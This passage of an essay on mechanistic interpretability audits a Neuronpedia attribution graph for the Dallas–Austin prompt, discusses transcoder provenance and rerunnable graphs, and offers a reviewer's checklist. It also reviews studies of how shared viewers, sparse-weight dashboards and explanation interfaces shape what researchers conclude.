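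The group names are safer because the link contains them. But authors who host their own feature files can change a dashboard without changing the link, and their dashboards go offline if their server does. A paper that relies on labels or examples should include a dated copy of them.

### An audit of the Dallas link

Hanna and colleagues name their larger cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as the source of the Dallas graph, but the feature numbers in the link are too low to have come from it. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* lists about 98,000 features per layer for that CLT, and its own "Dallas" feature in layer 0 is number 92,499. Every feature number in the link is below 16,384. If the numbers were spread evenly, the chance that all 21 distinct features would be that low would be about one in 20 quadrillion.

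A reader can't tell from feature numbers alone that a graph used per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Circuit-tracer's smaller cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,384 features per layer, the same as the Gemma Scope PLTs, so feature numbers from either set would look alike.

Comparing the link's groups with the dashboards can separate these two possibilities. On Neuronpedia, feature 21:5943 in the Gemma Scope set promotes the names of cities, and the link puts it in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". Feature 7:6861 has the automatic labels "legal citations and names of places in Texas" and "Texas legal cases", and the link puts it in the "Texas" group. Two matches this close would be very unlikely if the numbers came from the smaller CLT, because the Gemma Scope features with the same numbers would then be unrelated to the link's groups.

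Neuronpedia's graph page also lists gemma-fact-dallas-austin under the Gemma Scope set, which it describes as "Per Layer Transcoders". Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 announcement that its Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope. Lin announced the open CLTs for Gemma-2-2B later, in August 2025.

The linked graph therefore uses PLTs. Either the paper names the wrong transcoders, or the authors repeated the analysis with a CLT and linked to the older graph. The second explanation fits the dates, but the public records can't confirm it.

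The link also helps distinguish between the paper's two wordings of the prompt. The prompt ends in "Dallas is" in the text and in "its capital in" in the heading above the probabilities. Both versions have 11 tokens, but the words are in different positions. The table counts the start marker as position 0.

| Word | Prompt in the text | Prompt in the heading | Matching group in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
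| "capital" | 4 | 9 | 4 ("capital") |
| "state" | 7 | 4 | 7 ("state") |
| "Dallas" | 9 | 6 | 9 ("Texas") |

The link and the prompt that Neuronpedia displays for the graph both match the text, but the probabilities before and after the intervention may belong to the other prompt. Running both prompts through Gemma-2-2B would show which one gives "Austin" a probability of 44.1%.

Both discrepancies affect anyone who tries to repeat the test. Someone who follows the paper's text, loads the large CLT and steers feature 5943 of layer 21 will change an unrelated feature. Someone who uses the heading's prompt and steers position 9 will change the features at "capital" instead of "Dallas". Neither discrepancy refutes the claim about Texas, since Birardi and Paulo also found Texas features with a CLT.

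The same confusion appears in the paper by Alagbe and colleagues, who made their analogy graphs with Gemma Scope's PLTs but call the PLTs "a 26-layer cross-layer transcoder". The type matters for their conclusions because they divide the model's work into three phases by layer, and CLTs tend to move influence into the earliest layers. But they also give the exact name of the transcoder set, so readers can correct the description, and they list all five prompts, the generation settings and the steering strengths.

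### Graphs that others can rerun

For an open model with public transcoders, a reader can generate a new graph, try other prompts and steer the features instead of relying on the stored graph. Neuronpedia offers this for Gemma-2-2B and several Qwen models, and added Gemma 3 in early 2026. To reproduce the stored graph, the reader needs the exact prompt, the model, the transcoders' full name, the settings and the software version.

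Authors should state the settings even if they used the defaults, because the defaults vary. The edge threshold is 0.85 in both the graph server's example requests and the analogy study by Alagbe and colleagues, which is lower than in circuit-tracer's command-line tool or the paper's sample code. The limit on feature nodes is also lower than the tool's default, at 5,000 in the server's examples and 3,000 in the analogy study. A saved request is not a complete record, because whoever starts the server chooses the transcoders then, and the example requests include the model's name but not the transcoders.

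A version number may not identify the software. According to its package record, version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer came from a repository belonging to a user named Caerii, but the citation entry that Hanna and colleagues provide points to Decode Research's repository. The two repositories may contain the same code, but a reader can't tell from the version number. The package record also includes a commit identifier, which avoids this problem because it refers to one exact state of the code.

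Outsiders can view but not rerun Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia. They can open the nodes, read the examples, follow the edges and regroup the features. This is enough to find a label that doesn't fit its examples or a strong path missing from the published diagram. But without the model and its transcoders, they can't test a feature on a new sentence, trace a reworded prompt or repeat an intervention, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of those tests. The same limits apply to an uploaded graph of an open model if the transcoders are private.

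System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can raise the same difficulty. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features. Outsiders can't inspect that model's internals, so claims about its features need more published detail than claims about Gemma-2-2B, which readers can test themselves.

A graph that can be rerun isn't stronger evidence until someone reruns it. MechInterp-Replication, a community project that Neuronpedia featured in April 2026, can help with this by having an AI coding agent repeat a published study on a chosen model and submit the results in a standard form.

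Regenerating one graph also doesn't show how the authors chose it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does explain how its graphs were chosen. For each model and transcoder, its authors generated up to 200 graphs, with a limit of 100,000 feature nodes per graph, from prompts in a public text sample. They kept prompts of 8 to 20 tokens without repetition, on which the model predicted the right next token without too much confidence. The graph file has no fields for these selection rules, but because the paper states them, another group can draw its own sample and check whether the paper's percentages hold.

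### A reviewer's checklist

A claim can still be true when an item is missing. The last column shows what a reviewer can do, or how far to trust the claim, until the authors supply that item.

| Check | Where to look | If it is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim cover one prompt or a whole task? | Paper | Read it as a claim about the prompt in the graph |
| Is the prompt the same in the text, figures and link? | Token positions in the link | Run each version and compare the probabilities |
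| Which transcoders did the authors use? | Transcoder fields in the graph file | Compare feature numbers and dashboards with each public set |
| Which software and settings? | Optional fields in the graph file | Ask for the commit identifier and the full command |
| Do the scores apply to the full graph or the pruned one? | Paper | Calculate them from the raw graph, or disregard comparisons |
| Who wrote the labels, and when? | Dashboard, or a dated copy | Read the examples before the label |
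| Which text sample do the examples come from? | Dashboard or paper | Test the feature on a known dataset |
| Which influential nodes did the analyst leave out? | Graph with the filter relaxed | Look for routes that bypass the claimed steps |
| Which features, positions, strengths and patching mode did the interventions use? | Paper or saved requests | Treat the circuit as a hypothesis |
| Did random features get the same treatment? | Paper | Don't count a weakened answer as support |
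| How many prompts did the authors try, and how did they choose them? | Paper | Assume that the graph is one of the clearest |
| Can outsiders run the model and transcoders? | Public repositories | Check the graph for consistency, and ask for more detail on the tests |

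## How a common viewer affects which claims are made

Attribution graphs on Neuronpedia share one layout, and their nodes open similar dashboards. This makes claims easier to check and compare. It also makes some claims much easier to produce than others, so the published circuits may be an unrepresentative sample of what happens inside language models.

### What a common format makes possible

On Neuronpedia, readers can open the features behind a claim. Feature 12928 in layer 1 of a CLT for Gemma-2-2B appears in a Dallas graph with the automatic label "AssemblyCulture". The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* names it "(texas) related", based on how the feature responds to short test prompts. One of the feature's top passages on Neuronpedia is a Texan government document that mentions Texas and Austin. One passage doesn't settle which name is better, but readers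 of a printed diagram would have had no passages to consult.

A common format also let researchers compare eleven transcoder designs in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues could rank designs from several teams on GPT-2 because every design produced graphs with a replacement score for the same prompts. Three common activation functions did about equally well. A linear connection from input to output mostly didn't help on GPT-2 but gave some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. The teams also found that a transcoder should have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, because pruning removes the surplus better than training does.

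Teams that all choose their designs by replacement score may also end up with the same fault in their graphs, because a CLT can raise this score by skipping steps.

Outsiders can build on the graph files without training anything, as Michael Kenney did with circuit-motifs, which counts recurring patterns of connections. In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney ran it on 99 graphs from nine kinds of task. The most distinctive pattern was the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. For each graph, the tool compared the number of loops with the number in 1,000 randomly rewired versions:

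$$z = \frac{\text{count in the real graph} - \text{average count in the random graphs}}{\text{standard deviation in the random graphs}}$$

Feedforward loops were more common than in the random graphs in all 99 real graphs, with an average $z$ of 25.7. But the post's description of the random graphs conflicts with its results. The post says their edges all run from earlier to later layers, as in a real graph, which rules out mutual connections between nodes. Yet it also reports that patterns with mutual connections are much rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones ($z$ of about −16), which is possible only if the random graphs contain some.

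The random graphs therefore seem to have had edges running backwards. In a graph whose edges all run one way, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop, so part of the excess may come from the direction of the edges in the real graphs. Because the tool and the graphs are public, anyone can correct the comparison and run it again.

The type of transcoder also affects the result. Kenney compared PLT and CLT graphs of Claude Haiku for the same 21 prompts. Feedforward loops were the leading pattern in all 21 PLT graphs, but simple chains led in 13 of the CLT graphs. A claim that loops dominate a model's computation would therefore depend partly on which type of transcoder was used.

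Shared tools also make replication easier. Lin and colleagues describe a first use of the MechInterp-Replication project, which used six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. Small replications can also produce negative results that a larger project might not publish. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* tests the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for reading what a model is about to write from its intermediate activations. On 60 prompts and at all 11 layers, it recovered GPT-2's next word less well than the older logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. A result from one small 2019 model can't show how the method does on larger ones, but it is evidence against any claim that the method works on every model.

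### Where the work gathers

Most public graphs are of small models. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the behaviours people study in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph page also works best with short prompts. In August 2025, Lin added a switch that spreads out graphs of more than 16 tokens, because their nodes were too crowded to select accurately. The Dallas prompt has 11 tokens, so its graph fits without the switch.

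Each graph also explains a prediction at one position. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions whether graphs can cover thousands of tokens and whether they can explain something other than the score of a next word, such as the activity of a chosen feature. Until they can, a researcher who wants to know how a model keeps track of a long conversation has to use another method or study a much narrower question.

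The viewer only partly explains why claims tend to be about short prompts, single next words and models that already have transcoders. Transcoders are expensive to train, and long prompts take far more computation than short ones. Researchers also studied single next words before Neuronpedia had graphs. In 2023, for example, they studied how GPT-2 predicts the number that completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

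Ready-made material probably influences what newcomers study. When Anthropic released the graph-making code, it supplied graphs it hadn't yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. This saved people work, but it meant Anthropic had chosen the prompts.

The Dallas prompt shows how often one example can recur:

| Work | Use of the Dallas prompt | Model | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
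| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Introductory example | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic's CLT |
| Hanna and colleagues | Demonstration of circuit-tracer | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope PLTs (in the linked graph) |
| Lin | Demonstration of steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope PLTs |
| Birardi and Paulo | Test of automatic grouping | Gemma-2-2B | Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT |
| Arora and colleagues | Test of neuron circuits and automatic grouping | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons |
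| Lin and colleagues | Demonstration of attention nodes | Qwen3-1.7B | OpenMOSS's features |

Kenney also uses it as the worked example for circuit-motifs, and it is the sample graph on Neuronpedia's home page.

A familiar example helps developers find broken tools. If a new method can't find a Texas step in Gemma-2-2B, the method is probably at fault. But success on this prompt is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. Birardi and Paulo's feature groups, for instance, worked far better for state capitals than for painters' first names. Developers also know which steps they expect to see, and may adjust a method until those steps appear. Results are stronger evidence when the developers chose the prompts before they finished the method.

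The scores and panels on Neuronpedia may also influence what people report, though the evidence for this is indirect. For example, the probe-prompting post used the site's replacement and completeness scores as part of its validation, while steering experiments were still only planned. The post notes that these scores hardly differ between ways of grouping the features, because all the groupings pinned the same nodes. So the scores that were easiest to get could not be used to answer the post's main question. Birardi and Paulo's later paper on the method reports thousands of interventions, so the convenient scores at most delayed the better test.

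### Shared transcoders and independent confirmation

If two groups find the same circuit with the same transcoders, a fault in the transcoders can mislead both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a transcoder creates a false step, and a separate 10% chance that a group's own analysis leads it to the same false step. One group is then wrong with a probability of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$. The chance that two groups are both wrong depends on what they share:

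$$\text{separate transcoders: } 0.19^2 \approx 3.6\%, \qquad \text{shared transcoders: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 \approx 10.9\%$$

The second group still helps when it shares the transcoders, because it can catch mistakes in the analysis. But adding more groups could not bring the probability below 10%.

By this standard, the graph from Hanna and colleagues and Lin's steering demonstration are not separate confirmations of the Texas step, because they use the same model and the same PLTs. Lin's demonstration adds evidence by changing the model's output, but it still relies on the same features. Birardi and Paulo's CLT was trained separately to imitate the same model, so their result helps rule out a fault in the PLTs. The neuron circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needs no transcoder and is the most independent of these results, but it can't confirm what happens in Gemma-2-2B because it is from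 a different model.

Shared labels cause a similar problem. Several groups may call a feature "Texas" because they all saw the same automatic label when they hovered over the node. To get an independent label, an analyst has to label the feature from its examples, preferably drawn from a new text sample, before seeing the existing label.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is a better model for replication. Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and compared the results with the circuit that the 2023 study found by other methods. Two groups using the same transcoders could easily have missed the differences between Goodfire's results and the earlier circuit.

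### Formats that had to change

Some models and units don't fit the usual dashboard. When people adapt the format, the new version may correct a distortion or may just select material that is easier to read.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to few others. In the version on Neuronpedia, both positive and negative values of a neuron carry meaning, so Lin and colleagues made dashboards with two lists of top examples and a separate label for each. One neuron is most positive on the Python keyword "for" and most negative on the function name "sorted". A dashboard showing only positive values would have misrepresented this neuron by omitting "sorted".

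The second list also gives readers another chance to see a meaningless pattern. If a neuron is nonzero on most tokens, both ends of its range could produce convincing examples by chance, as random directions in BERT did. Two-sided dashboards for random directions in the sparse model would show how often that happens.

The simplified Python dataset for the same model, which left out words the model had never learned, led to "more interpretable dashboards". This was partly a correction, since it is reasonable to test a model on the kind of text it learned from. But greater readability isn't evidence of accuracy, and the new dashboards can't show how the neurons behave on unfamiliar words. Publishing both versions, along with the share of each neuron's activity that fell on the removed words, would let readers judge how much the simplification hid.

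Lin and colleagues also developed a labelling method for this model because existing methods gave labels like "snippets of code". Their labels are more specific, such as "for loop and its iterable". A specific label is easier to prove wrong, but this helps only if someone tests it. According to the post, the release isn't fully validated.

Weightpedia, a separate site about the same model, makes a larger change by explaining individual weights and ranking examples by the effect of removing the weight, not by activation. This ranking corrects a basic weakness of dashboards, since a unit can be very active on a text without affecting the model's predictions there.

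Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, turn this idea into a test. They set a weight to zero and collect the places in a text sample where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of these places as short Python functions. To score a description $f$, they measure how much of the damage disappears when they restore the weight only where $f$ applies (recovery), or only where it doesn't (inverse):

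$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the intact model's prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ is the error without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ are the errors after the two partial restorations. Suppose the error is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the error to 2.002, while restoring it everywhere else lowers it only to 2.009. Recovery is then 0.8 and inverse is 0.1, which meet the test's thresholds of at least 0.75 for recovery and at most 0.25 for inverse. To pass, the description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that fit almost everything.

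The researchers then tested the best description for each weight on new text. The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples, reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
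| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse code model's pass rate is about three times that of Pythia-70m on the original text and almost 40 times in the last column. The last test is stricter because it requires a weight's average score to be reliably high, so some weights that fail it may still have a correct description. But nearly all of Pythia-70m's apparent successes disappeared. A label checked only against the passages used to write it could fail in the same way. Weightpedia's method still favours weights that a short rule can describe, but the paper reports how many weights have no such rule, so readers can see the extent of the selection.

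Images require a different change. For *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained their own per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts images as well as text. The model receives each image as 256 tokens, and a reader learns nothing from seeing one highlighted, so the researchers added heat maps of the image regions that the model's vision encoder attends to.

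These maps fill a gap, but they favour clear pictures because the researchers kept only the attention heads with the most concentrated attention in each contributing layer. Each map is for an image token rather than a feature, so two features active on the same token would get the same map. It shows where the information at that token came from, but not which part of the information activates the feature. The researchers also ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the results are weaker evidence about the original model.

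### How people read explanation displays

Readers can draw wrong conclusions from a page even when its information is correct. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a small neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score. The first listed how much each fact about the applicant had contributed, the second gave the smallest changes that would reach a target score, and the third showed curves of how the score would change as one fact varied.

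No single explanation could answer all of the researchers' questions, but participants rarely noticed this. All nine used the shape or steepness of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the current score, although the curves don't show that. The researchers then put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one dashboard. But participants often kept using their favorite and treated the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree.

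Someone reading a feature dashboard could make a similar mistake by taking a strong activation as evidence of a strong effect, then treating a matching promoted word as confirmation. The interviews show that extra panels can fail to correct a misreading, but they don't measure how often interpretability researchers misread dashboards. They had only nine participants and no comparison group, and they involved a very different kind of explanation. Expertise may not be enough to prevent misreadings, since Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

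Xuan and colleagues also ran an online study with 316 people, which tested a chatbot rather than a dashboard. When a participant asked something that the explanation couldn't answer, one version of the chatbot explained why. A second version also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Participants then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

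| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each fact | 49.3% correct | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% correct | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Participants hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. For the contribution explanation, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% without the chatbot to 80.4% with the full version. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from about 37% to 73%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. Still, the result suggests that stating the limits next to each panel would be an easy way to improve feature dashboards. For example, the promoted words could carry a note that they show only the feature's direct effect.

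An interface can also help people when it shows the information they need for the question they face. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a chat window that displayed six traits of a chatbot, such as empathy and toxicity. For each trait, the researchers found a direction $v$ in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing responses that showed the trait with responses that showed its opposite. The displayed score is the amount of that direction in the activation $a$ at the last token of the user's message:

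$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

In a randomised study, 246 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions and then judged its behaviour after a conversation. They did better with a display of the scores than without one (effect size 0.36, small to moderate). A display that updated with every message worked better than a fixed one, and the displays reduced overconfidence.

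Before the study, the researchers checked that the scores closely followed the trait levels they asked for in test instructions. Neuronpedia's readers usually have no such check for a feature's label. Participants also only had to predict behaviour, so the study doesn't show that people can judge from a display how a model produces an answer.

The study by Karny and colleagues is probably the work behind the "Drift Calibrator", a recent addition to Neuronpedia. The site's blog lists a post about the tool dated 15 October 2026. Neuronpedia describes the tool as a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab and credits it to the lab in its list of releases. Karny and colleagues work at the lab, and their interface has a "drift panel" that tracks changes in the chatbot's traits. The link between the tool and this study is an inference from the lab, the subject and the similar names. The version on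 Neuronpedia may also differ from the one in the study, so the study's results may not apply to it.

Other research involves people closer to Neuronpedia's usual audience. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ConceptViz, an interface for finding SAE features and checking what they represent, and evaluated it with two usage scenarios and a user study. They conclude that it makes this work more efficient and helps researchers form more accurate ideas of what features do. When judging feature claims, accuracy matters more than efficiency, because a faster interface can also speed up wrong labeling.

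A direct test of feature dashboards could borrow from several of these studies. Researchers would show experienced users real dashboards mixed with dashboards for random directions, and include some questions that the pages can't answer, such as whether the model relies on the feature. They would measure the share of random directions that users accept as meaningful and the share of unanswerable questions that users try to answer. These results would show how far to trust a claim based only on reading dashboards.
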